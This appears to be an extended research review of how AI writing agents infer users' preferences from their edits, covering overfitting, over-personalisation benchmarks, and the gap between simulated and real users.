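The analyst's statements can also conflict with her practice. If she says she never hedges but hedges in every flood note, she may be exaggerating, or the hedging may be a habit she would like to break. Her past notes can't show which. The most sensible standard is the rule she would accept after seeing both her statement and the notes that contradict it.

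### What people say about rules inferred from their own behaviour

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users statements that a language model had inferred from their conversations. The statements were claims about the users, such as their goals and habits, rather than working rules, but they raise the same question of whether a person endorses what was inferred. Participants rated 215 of the statements on several five-point scales and gave 77.2% of them a 4 or 5 for accuracy.

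Participants picked about half the statements because they stood out, and the researchers' system added the ones it scored as most sensitive, so the result doesn't estimate how often such inferences are right in general.

Anyone who learns rules from edits would recognize some of the errors. The system treated one participant's single request as a lasting pattern, and she wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time". Another participant had pasted in a job description, and the system took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. The analyst's agent could similarly mistake a colleague's style for hers if she gave it the colleague's note to shorten.

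Accurate statements weren't always welcome either. Participants judged 166 statements accurate but considered 23 of them not useful for the system to know. One woman agreed with a statement about how she plans things but couldn't see why the system would need it. Fifteen accurate statements made people uncomfortable. Some participants wanted to correct false statements, and others wanted to limit who could use true ones.

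The question "Do you endorse this rule?" therefore combines two separate questions. The analyst's agent could ask her whether a rule is true and, separately, whether she wants it kept. For the remark about the minister, she would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

### Does endorsement make a rule more accurate?

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's corrections to inferred preferences help to predict their choices. Their method turns a model's numerical weights into statements that people can edit:

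1. A language model receives pairs of options, such as two films, and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses these reasons into a small number of dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity.
3. It compares options on each dimension, which gives every option a score.
4. The method finds the direction in a model's vector space that best corresponds to each dimension.
5. From a person's choices, it estimates how much weight she gives each dimension.

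After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred from it, in words. They could affirm or remove each statement, or change its strength on a scale from "skip" to "love". The method combines these edits with the choices by finding the weights θ that minimise

−Σₜ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ is the difference between the two options on each dimension, and yₜ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term favours weights that explain her choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the last pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by her edits. μ sets the strength of this pull.

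Suppose the analyst chooses a short note that opens with the recommendation over a long one that ends with it. Her choice is evidence for both "likes early recommendations" and "likes short notes", and doesn't show which feature mattered. If she then removes the statement about length, θ̄ becomes zero for length, and the last term pulls the weight on length back down.

In the experiment, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how accurately the model predicted choices it hadn't trained on. It also shows how strongly people preferred the new summary of their preferences, with a positive rating favouring the new summary.

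| What was added | Dilemmas: accuracy | Films: accuracy | Dilemmas: preference for summary | Films: preference for summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Changing their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The last two rows show the gain over using the named dimensions without edits. Naming the dimensions helped most, even without edits, because it directed the model towards features people might care about. Edits usually helped too, most of all after a few choices and less as the number of choices grew, so the analyst's corrections should help most when the agent is still new to her.

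The exception is the film experiment in which people affirmed or removed statements. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries, but predictions didn't improve. People may simply like a summary that contains their own corrections. Removing a statement is also an imprecise correction, since someone who mildly likes action films can only keep "you love action" or delete it.

The comparison is imperfect because people judged summaries that used settings fixed in advance, while the accuracy figures use settings the researchers selected afterwards. Still, the analyst may approve of a rule that is a poor guide to her next edit.

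### Reasons and features that accompany them

A rule can predict someone's choices well and still give the wrong reason for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume she chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically, although her choice fits both explanations.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first posted October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for the features behind people's rankings of AI answers in seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represented each pair of answers by about four active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only descriptions that another model could use to identify the feature in new pairs. They then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance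 of winning, controlling for the answer's length.

On average, predictions from the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a conventional reward model's did. Features with readable descriptions therefore accounted for most of what could be predicted about people's choices. But the predictions used the features' numerical values, which a short description only partly conveys, so the descriptions alone would probably predict less.

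Some annotators had also explained why they preferred an answer. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs, and 60.4% matched at least one. When four randomly chosen inactive features were used instead, 33.3% matched. The features evidently captured some of people's reasons, although many of the matches could be coincidence. A mismatch doesn't prove the feature wrong, because the annotator's explanation may have been brief or mistaken.

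A feature can predict people's choices accurately and still be misleading about what they want. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was more likely because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seemed a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. An agent with the rule "avoid sustainability" would have predicted these rankings well but failed a user who wanted advice on greener travel.

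Readable features make it easier to decide what a model should learn. In the same dataset, an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. Adjusting only that preference for each person left political preferences unchanged and improved predictions slightly, by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations.

The researchers also found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on AI answers, often voted against refusals of harmful requests. They used this description to choose which votes to change, reversed up to 1,000 of those that showed the pattern most strongly, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests.

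Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these features are only correlated with people's preferences. Finding the reasons for those preferences takes a different kind of evidence. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which features mattered as well as which option they prefer. Someone who says she picked a mushroom for its colour and shape also implies that its weight may not matter to her.

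The analyst's agent could ask a similar question about money and decisions, or wait for a note that involves one without the other, such as a request for the minister to approve a new bus-stop name at no cost. It could draft that note twice, once with the recommendation first and once with it last, and let her choose.

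## When do inferred rules overfit?

A rule that fits every edit so far, like the one about notes that mention money, can go wrong on new tasks in four ways:

- A detail of one task becomes a rule. The analyst deletes a paragraph on cycling because the minister read about it the day before, and the agent writes "Leave out cycling".
- The agent applies a rule everywhere that is right only in one context. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes concise writing, which is no reason to leave required detail out of a team report.
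- A rule corrects the habits of one drafting model and overshoots with the next. "Make it shorter" is a typical case.
- A rule outlives the preference behind it. A new minister wants the evidence first, the analyst changes how she writes, and the agent still opens with the recommendation.

An inferred rule can overshoot when the model changes, because an edit shows only the difference between a draft and what the person wants. Suppose a model writes notes of about 600 words and an analyst cuts them to 400. The agent infers the rule "make it shorter". Its developer then switches to a model that writes 400 words by default, but with the old rule in its prompt, the new model writes 270. The rule "write about 400 words" would have worked for both models.

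### One preference for every document

Gao and colleagues' 2024 experiment with GPT-4 provides the clearest measurement of the harm from applying an inferred rule too broadly. Alongside CIPHER, they ran two agents that each inferred a single preference for all documents. The first drafted five documents without learning, then inferred a preference from the edits and used it for the remaining 195. The second kept revising its preference, using all the edits so far.

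| Agent | Summaries: edit cost | Change | Emails: edit cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | | 31,103 | |
| One preference, from the first five edits | 65,218 | +35% | 24,562 | −21% |
| One preference, revised continually | 57,915 | +20% | 26,852 | −14% |

Both agents saved editing on emails, but on summaries they made more work for the user than an agent that learned nothing. The result is firmer for the continually revised preference, which had a standard deviation of 2,210 over three runs. For the preference from five edits, the standard deviation was 17,466, slightly more than the increase in editing. That result probably depended heavily on which five documents came first.

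A wrong inferred preference can leave the user with more to edit than no preference would. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because a stated preference pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by default. For example, if the agent has learned to write tweets with emojis, a user who wants bullet points has to rewrite a tweet instead of rearranging a plain paragraph.

The inferred preferences matched the right source less often on summaries (0.218 and 0.233) than on emails (0.263 and 0.243), but all of these scores are close to chance, so accuracy doesn't explain why the same methods helped with one task and hurt with the other. It seems more likely that the email preferences were easier to reconcile. A short, friendly email partly satisfies most of them, whereas a summary can't easily be a tweet, a bulleted list and a second-person story at once.

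The paper doesn't report how much editing each document source needed, which would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the single preference should have reduced editing on the documents it suited and increased it on the rest. It is also hard to tell whether the preference was too broad or based on too little evidence, though the continually revised preference eventually drew on well over a hundred edits and still did harm. The agent that inferred its preference from five similar documents each time did reduce editing. That agent could also see the old edits while drafting, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the relevance of edits matters more than their number.

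The experiment can't say anything about the other two failures. GPT-4 wrote every draft, and the simulated user's preferences never changed.

### The right preference in the wrong situation

Older tests of agent memory mostly measure whether an agent can find what it has stored. In four such tests, Xiang and colleagues found that the agent retrieved enough evidence and still answered wrongly in only 5.8% to 13.7% of cases. Several tests from 2026 instead measure *over-personalisation*, where a model applies a genuine preference in a situation that doesn't call for it.

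Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave models the stored profiles of ten invented users and had the models write to 39 formal recipients, such as a tax official or a loan officer. Each profile contained five preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting, and human annotators had decided which ones suited each letter. Some letters were clearly inappropriate, including a loan application that opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

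The researchers then added an instruction to include preferences that suited the task and suppress the others. The table shows how often four models from late 2025 applied each kind of preference, as judged by another language model:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
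| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

All the models recalled the preferences perfectly when asked. One sentence in the prompt prevented much of the misuse and had little downside, so it is an obvious first step for anyone building an agent like the analyst's.

It helps less when the situation is subtler than a letter to a tax official. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the user's request are the same in both situations, but only one calls for the preference. Lu, Wu and Zhang tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models chose from four prepared replies, seven of the eight got both situations right in 54% to 66% of pairs. When the models wrote their own replies, each of the eight got both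 right in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%.

In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when picking from the list of replies, but when writing its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, though someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with that advice. They also excluded answers that covered both cases, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", which a person might find useful. The success rates may therefore make the models look somewhat worse than users would find them.

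A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate only from 17.9% to 26.8%.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models choose better than they write. On the BenchPreS letters, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them. When it wrote the letters, they reflected those same preferences strongly, with an average score of 9.44 out of 10. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model leaned towards applying a preference with the score

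s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised this score, s. The model could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, but it became more likely to apply both. Subtracting a constant from s corrected this. For example, if the model gives "apply" a probability of 0.7, s is about 0.85. Subtracting 1 makes it negative, so the model suppresses the preference. To do this, a developer needs access to the model's probabilities and labelled examples for estimating the constant.

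A simpler method is to have the model label each preference before writing. Jang and colleagues found that this reduced misuse in all four models they tried it on, but by very different amounts. Gemma's score for unsuitable preferences fell from 9.44 to 1.83, while Ministral 3 8B's fell only from 9.33 to 8.62.

People seem to find such judgements easier than models do. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had people and models classify whether the response to a request should ignore a preference, take it into account or follow it closely. For instance, a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to doesn't want the strong rhythms he usually likes. People recognised 86% of the preferences that should be ignored, while four models recognised 6% to 38%. Part of that gap may come from the three-way choice. When Jang and colleagues reduced it to "apply"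 or "suppress" and tested other models, those models rejected 74% to 81% of the unsuitable preferences.

### Learning a detail or a proxy

Those tests supplied the preference, whereas *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had models infer it from eight earlier conversations in which a simulated user gave feedback. One user, a researcher, wants classical methods in papers with Dr Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr Park. The score, out of 100, combines how much of the true preference a model finds with how much it adds that doesn't belong.

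The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 55.8. It scored 76.3 when given only the conversations that shared the new request's preference. DeepSeek-R1 had taken the preference from the wrong context in 86% of 50 of its worst answers, and Llama 3.1 405B had done so in 40% of 50 of its worst.

Most models did better when a user's preference had changed over time than when it differed between contexts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to favour recent conversations, which usually contained the new preference. The same tendency would mislead an agent if the latest conversation was an exception.

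The easiest way to detect whether an agent has learned a one-off detail is to change the details. *ICLWorld* (2026) describes agents that learned computer tasks from demonstrations and were then tested on either the demonstrated case or a new one. Weaker models that learned from video succeeded 84.6% of the time on the demonstrated case but only 46.2% on a new one, so they had largely been repeating what they saw. The strongest models stayed above 85% on both. The test covered only 13 tasks, but the results suggest that stronger models are less prone to this failure, at least when the rule is visible in the demonstration.

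A written preference can also become less useful in a new setting. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that GPT-5.5's score fell from 86.9 to 78.0, and DeepSeek-v4-pro's from 86.4 to 76.5, when a household task moved to a different room with different objects. The paper treats these losses as small and argues that putting a preference into words removes details of the scene. However, a drop of nine or ten points could mean that some of those details remained.

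A proxy is harder to detect than a detail because it keeps working as long as it accompanies the real reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested trained preference models, which score texts with numbers instead of written rules, by varying one feature at a time, such as length or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The models had evidently learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

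An agent can also guess a person's preferences from facts about her instead of learning them from her edits. If it infers that the analyst likes formal prose because she works for a government department, it may be right without having learned anything from her. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests whether models' personalised claims about invented users are grounded, stereotyped or fabricated. It reports that 12 models went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of these claims. To rule out lucky guesses, *APM* (2026) proposes linking users' attributes to their style preferences at random, so that a model that relies on stereotypes gains nothing on average and can succeed only by learning from the conversations.

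### A held-out test

The analyst's agent can measure overfitting by testing a rule on notes it didn't learn from. In this illustration, all the figures are invented:

| Notes | Mean edit cost without the rule | With the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the rule came from | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| New notes of the same kind | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Notes of another kind | 100 | 130 | −30 |

The first two rows show overfitting. The rule seemed to save 60, but only 10 of that carried over to new notes of the same kind, so the rule must contain details that suited only the original notes. The last row shows that the rule's scope is too broad, because the analyst would be better off without it on notes of another kind.

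These faults need separate fixes. Restricting the rule to the right kind of note would prevent the loss of 30 but leave the saving at 10. Removing the accidental details might increase the saving, but the agent would still apply the rule to the wrong notes.

For a fair comparison, the agent could randomly choose whether to use the rule in drafting each new note, and the analyst could edit the note without knowing whether it did. This would take many notes. If the amount of editing per note has a standard deviation of 60, detecting a difference of 30 at two standard errors takes about 32 notes in each group, and detecting a difference of 10 takes about 290. One person can therefore detect a rule that does serious harm, but will seldom have enough notes to confirm that a rule helps a little.

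Changing the drafting model also changes the baseline. Suppose the new model's notes need 60 units of editing without the rule and 80 with it. The rule now adds editing, but anyone who compared 80 with the old baseline of 100 would think it was still helping.

### What the remedies cost

The agent could wait for several matching edits before it stores a rule. This filters out most one-off details, much as PREDICT's validation step does. But if the analyst writes one budget note a quarter and the agent needs three edits, the rule won't help her until nine months after her first correction. Matching edits also do little to settle the rule's scope, as the Bayesian example showed.

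Corrections can also repair hasty inferences. *MindMemOS* (2026), like TellOnce, distinguishes corrections meant only for the current task from lasting ones. Its memory system doesn't store the task-only corrections, but it can use them to fix or delete a memory that wrongly preserved a one-off detail.

Applying an inferred rule narrowly by default limits the damage if the rule is wrong. An agent that inferred "recommendation first" from an analyst's correction would at first apply it only to notes asking the same minister for a decision. The drawback is that the analyst may have to repeat the correction for the permanent secretary, the finance team and anyone else who wants the recommendation first.

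Retrieving rules by context spares her some of that repetition. In CUPID, all ten models improved when given only the relevant conversations, most by 20 to 30 points. That was with perfect retrieval, though, and CIPHER's retrieval was close to random on emails. Similarity of subject is also the wrong test for many preferences. In PairPref, a relevance filter let the preference through in both situations in 98.6% of pairs, because the coffee preference is relevant to any question about coffee. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents, which made wrong assumptions when memories looked similar to the task but had a different structure.

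An agent can keep a rule broad by storing exceptions to it. "State costs plainly, unless the figures are in dispute" covers far more notes than a rule limited to one project. But the agent usually learns an exception only after getting a note wrong, and exceptions can overfit too. After an analyst corrects a note about a flood, the agent might add "except in flood notes" when the analyst meant the exception to apply to all forecasts.

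An expiry date removes rules that no longer match the person's preferences, but it also removes rules that are still right. If rules lapse after six months, a rule for the annual budget note will expire before the agent uses it again. It would make more sense to count the occasions on which a rule applied rather than months, and to have the agent check the rule with the analyst instead of deleting it. PAHF needs no expiry date, but it relies on the user to report the first mistake.

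### Too wide or too narrow

A rule can also be so narrow that the analyst has to keep making the same correction. "In notes to the minister about journey-time pilots, put the recommendation first" is correct, but it doesn't cover notes about bus lanes or bike hire. Feng and colleagues call the failure to use a relevant preference *under-personalisation*. They rarely saw it in the models they tested, but measures against over-personalisation can cause it. When Gemma labelled preferences before writing, its score for following the suitable ones fell from 8.23 to 6.81. The stricter instruction in PairPref made seven of the eight models less likely to choose the preference where it was relevant.

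The invented figures from the held-out test show how to weigh the two errors. Applying the rule to the wrong kind of note costs the analyst 30, and withholding it from the right kind costs her the 10 it would have saved. If p is the probability that a new note is of the right kind, the agent should apply the rule when

10p > 30(1 − p),

which means when p is above 0.75. If the rule saved 50 on the right kind of note, the threshold would fall to 0.375. An agent can therefore afford to apply a good rule more widely than a mediocre one.

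The same calculation shows when to ask. Suppose answering a question takes the analyst as much effort as 5 units of editing, and she always knows the answer. Asking then takes the least expected effort when 10p and 30(1 − p) are both greater than 5, which means p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. The agent should leave the rule out if p is lower and apply it without asking if p is higher.

The agent can also discover that a rule is too narrow more easily than that it is too wide. If a rule is too narrow, the analyst makes the same edit in several kinds of note, and the agent can use those edits to widen it. If a rule is too wide, the agent finds out only if she reads the draft closely enough to undo the rule's effect. When the agent sends routine replies on its own, the recipient will see the mistake before she does. New rules should therefore start narrow when the agent's text goes out unread,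 while a wider start is less risky for notes that the analyst will edit anyway.

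## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

How widely an agent should apply a rule depends on how much editing the rule saves. Most published figures for that saving come from experiments in which a language model plays the user. These experiments are useful for comparing methods, but they predict poorly how much work a person would save, because people edit less than simulated users do and for a wider range of reasons.

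### Why researchers simulate the user

Researchers use simulated users mainly because studies with people take much longer. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that remember a user's preferences between sessions, with 10,000 simulated sessions for each agent. In its small study with people, 12 sessions took each person about an hour and a half. At that pace, 10,000 sessions would take about 1,250 hours. A simulated user can also repeat a task with another agent without remembering the first attempt. And because researchers write the simulated user's preferences, they can check an inferred rule against the true one.

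That last advantage also makes the simulation less realistic. Suppose a researcher simulates the analyst by prompting a model with "recommendation first, plain costs". The model receives those words every time it edits, so it can apply them to the two-hundredth note as strictly as to the first. The real analyst has no such prompt, and she skims some notes, tires of others and may be wrong about what she wants, as the people in the study by Lai and colleagues were about urgency.

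Some simulations also make users enforce their preferences consistently. Mehri and colleagues' simulated users work towards an answer with the agent's help, but they use that help only if it follows their preferences. Otherwise they restate the preference. The researchers acknowledge that real people can often use information that comes in a form they dislike. The simulated user, played by Llama 3.3 70B, didn't always behave as intended, and it performed so poorly on coding tasks that the researchers left those tasks out.

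### The same experiment with GPT-4o and with people

Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' experiment twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. In both versions, GPT-4o also summarised short Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. There were three agents:

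- The baseline agent learned nothing.
- The in-context agent had the user's last five summaries and edits in its prompt.
- The written-preferences agent kept a list of inferred preferences and updated it after each edit.

The simulation used 20 articles and four audiences, with three runs for each combination of audience and agent. Gröner and Chiou mainly measured the BERTScore between each draft and its edited version, so a high score means the user changed little. In the simulation, BERTScore and edit distance had a correlation of −0.99, so the two measures were almost interchangeable there.

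Both learning agents beat the baseline after one edited example, but neither improved significantly between the second article and the last. The written preferences helped with every audience except managers, for whom the baseline did about as well. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were evidently close to what GPT-4o treated as suitable for a manager.

The human version had ten articles and two audiences, children and managers. The researchers compared each group's first summary with its last:

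| Agent | People | Did drafts need less change by the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | No significant improvement (p = .291) |
| In-context examples | 13 | No significant improvement (p = .311) |
| Written preferences | 8 | Yes (p = .003) |

Gröner and Chiou distrust the one positive result. All eight people in that group seem to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing, and their work showed signs of fatigue. They also waited longer for each summary because their agent needed an extra step to infer preferences. The study's exclusions removed a disproportionate share of this group, and those who remained may have been the ones content with quick, light edits. Someone who stops trying by the tenth summary will edit little, so her last draft will score well even if it is bad.

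The researchers conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation for these participants, although the simulation results alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### What people changed

The clearest differences were in the summaries for children:

| Edited summaries for children | GPT-4o as the user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 157.3 | 87.6 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |
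| Different words as a share of all words | .66 | .75 |

GPT-4o wrote long, simple, lively texts, while people often just deleted text. The last row partly follows from the first, because longer texts repeat more words.

One participant editing for a child audience received a summary of NotebookLM, Google's research tool, and removed the release dates and the kinds of customer but kept the phrases "AI-driven" and "podcast-like format". From this edit the agent inferred 11 preferences, including brevity, a factual tone and a lack of imagery. These describe the edit fairly well, but the instructions had asked for something exciting and fun to listen to. The edit didn't attempt this, so the agent could hardly have inferred it.

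Other participants put in more work. One rewrote the tenth summary, about a messaging app that allowed only emojis, to begin "A while back, there was a silly and fun app", and added 13 emojis. This person's agent had five earlier edits in its prompt, yet its draft still mentioned venture capital and "amassing 70,000 reserved usernames". Those edits probably showed what the person wanted, but GPT-4o failed to use them.

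Besides omitting how much shorter a text had become, the written preferences contained very little about which parts people had cut or why.

BERTScore was almost as weak a guide to people's ratings of the drafts as edit distance was, with a correlation of 0.37.

### How far to trust the comparison

The final human sample was 30 of the 76 people recruited. Sixty-four finished, and the researchers then excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged.

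The second exclusion is hard to justify for people writing for managers. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the drafts about 22 points more suitable for managers than for children, so leaving the first draft unchanged may have been sensible. Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with those 16 people included, and again only the written-preferences group improved. They report p = .002 for that result, but their test statistic, t(14) = 2.24, gives a one-sided p of about .02.

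The groups were also too small to show that in-context examples don't help people. With 13 participants, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Both learning methods were simpler than the ones they imitate, and neither retrieved edits from similar documents. That probably mattered little here, because each person wrote for one audience and every earlier edit was relevant. A more serious limitation is that the study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might infer more from the same edits.

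The assigned audience may matter most. Participants had to imagine what suits children or managers, and their instructions warned them not to spend too long on each summary. The analyst has written for ministers for years and has to answer for her notes, so she has more reason to edit carefully. Her habits are also probably more consistent than participants' guesses about what suits children. The study may therefore understate what an agent could learn from her edits.

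### People in the CIPHER experiment

Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people in 2024. In the first, seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared pairs of summaries and chose the higher-quality one, and the majority decided each pair. CIPHER won 11 of 15 pairs (73.3%) against the agent that used past edits as examples. If the two were equally good, CIPHER would still win at least 11 pairs about 6% of the time. The evaluators judged general quality, which may differ from what a particular user wants.

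The paper reports a 23.7% win rate for CIPHER against the oracle. That figure is impossible with 15 pairs decided by majority, where three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%, and it doesn't match any share of the 105 individual votes. CIPHER evidently lost most of the comparisons, but the exact figure is unreliable.

For the second check, three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries from CIPHER and the oracle without knowing which was which. The researchers told them which preference to apply and asked them to leave a summary unchanged if it already matched that preference.

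| | CIPHER | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Total edit distance, average per person | 211 | 98 |
| Summaries left unchanged | 60% | 76.7% |

CIPHER's summaries needed about twice as much editing as the oracle's when real people edited them, compared with five times as much when GPT-4 played the user. The ranking held for real people, but the gap was much smaller.

This check provides little evidence about latent preferences, because the editors had their preferences in writing. It also left out the agent that learned nothing, so it can't show how much editing CIPHER would save a person.

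### People who had to enforce a preference

The human study by Mehri and colleagues comes closer to repeated work with an agent. Its 19 volunteers were from a university, with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each had three consecutive sessions with an agent with memory and three with one without, first on coding and then on a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. The agent with memory reviewed each session afterwards and wrote down the preferences it had inferred.

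| | Coding, session 1 | Coding, session 3 | Mixed, session 1 | Mixed, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, with memory | 7.95 | 6.26 | 7.68 | 4.68 |
| Turns, without memory | 9.68 | 10.05 | 8.68 | 7.05 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, with memory | 3.42 | 3.89 | 3.63 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction out of 5, without memory | 3.79 | 2.63 | 3.37 | 2.53 |

By the third session, people needed fewer turns and were more satisfied when the agent had memory. This agrees with the simulation, where memory reduced how often users had to restate a preference from 2.98 to 1.96 times per session for the strongest agent tested. In the coding sessions, though, the final gap in satisfaction arose more because satisfaction fell without memory than because it rose with memory, and it seems that having to repeat the same instructions annoyed people.

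The volunteers followed instructions much like the simulated user's. The researchers gave them preferences, such as starting with pseudocode, and required them to enforce these in every session. The volunteers could also add their own preferences, and the agent learned some of these, mostly about readability and presentation. But the study can't show how well the agent would learn from someone who corrects it only when they feel inclined to.

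Participants also reported that learned preferences worked less well than restating the preference in the session. The analyst may still want to include a short reminder in her request when a note is important, even if the agent has the rule.

### Would a better simulated user solve the problem?

Much of the evidence about simulated users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 problems, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

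This may be because simulated users behave differently from people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated users tended to give every detail at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas a person might complain. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions.

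A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a more realistic simulated user. GPT-4o scored 71.2 out of 100 for realism and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, on a scale that combines behaviour, the agent's success rate and ratings of the agent. The best simulated user reached 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to make it behave more like the people in the study. Some habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

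*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results, based on 909 conversations between people and models in mathematics tutoring and document creation. Simulated users given a profile of a person's background and message style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks. Document creation is closer to the analyst's work than changing flights. But a rank correlation measures only how closely simulated users and people agree on which assistants are better, not on how much better they are. If a simulated user doubled the apparent benefit of every method, the ranking would stay the same.

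Even the ranking can be wrong if the simulated user favours one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the simulated user gave a chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of checks on simulated users detected it. This risk applies to the CIPHER experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and played the user. A model might more easily satisfy preferences phrased in its own words and explain edits it made itself.

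Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers could test methods for inferring rules the same way, using simulated editors to narrow ten methods down to two, then having people use both on their own documents.

### How people edit their own work

Some experiments have used people's own material. DITTO's participants judged emails from a model trained on their writing, and one test of TellOnce started from one person's real corrections. Neither measured whether written rules reduced the person's editing in later work. Other studies don't test inferred rules, but they show what evidence people leave when they edit for themselves.

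In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people worked on texts for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone. For others, they edited an AI draft until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI-written text, and to other participants' edited texts, than to what the same person wrote alone.

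The participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as their own writing did. An agent that learned from these edits would therefore learn part of each person's style and much of the drafting model's.

People may also edit very little. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The researchers had planned to analyse the amount of editing, but edits were so rare and small that in one study they recorded only whether a writer had made any. An agent that needs several matching edits before it stores a rule could therefore take a long time to store one.

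The largest set of real edits comes from medicine. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from more than 50 specialties. In each, an AI product drafted a note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician could edit it before it went into the record. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. The clinician might have seen a test result or spoken to a colleague, for example.

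Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because the data are proprietary, and five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, a company that makes such software. Still, the estimate suggests that the writing simulations leave out edits that add private knowledge. GPT-4 edited Gao and colleagues' drafts to satisfy a stated preference and had no such knowledge, whereas the analyst has some to add whenever she has just spoken to the contractor.

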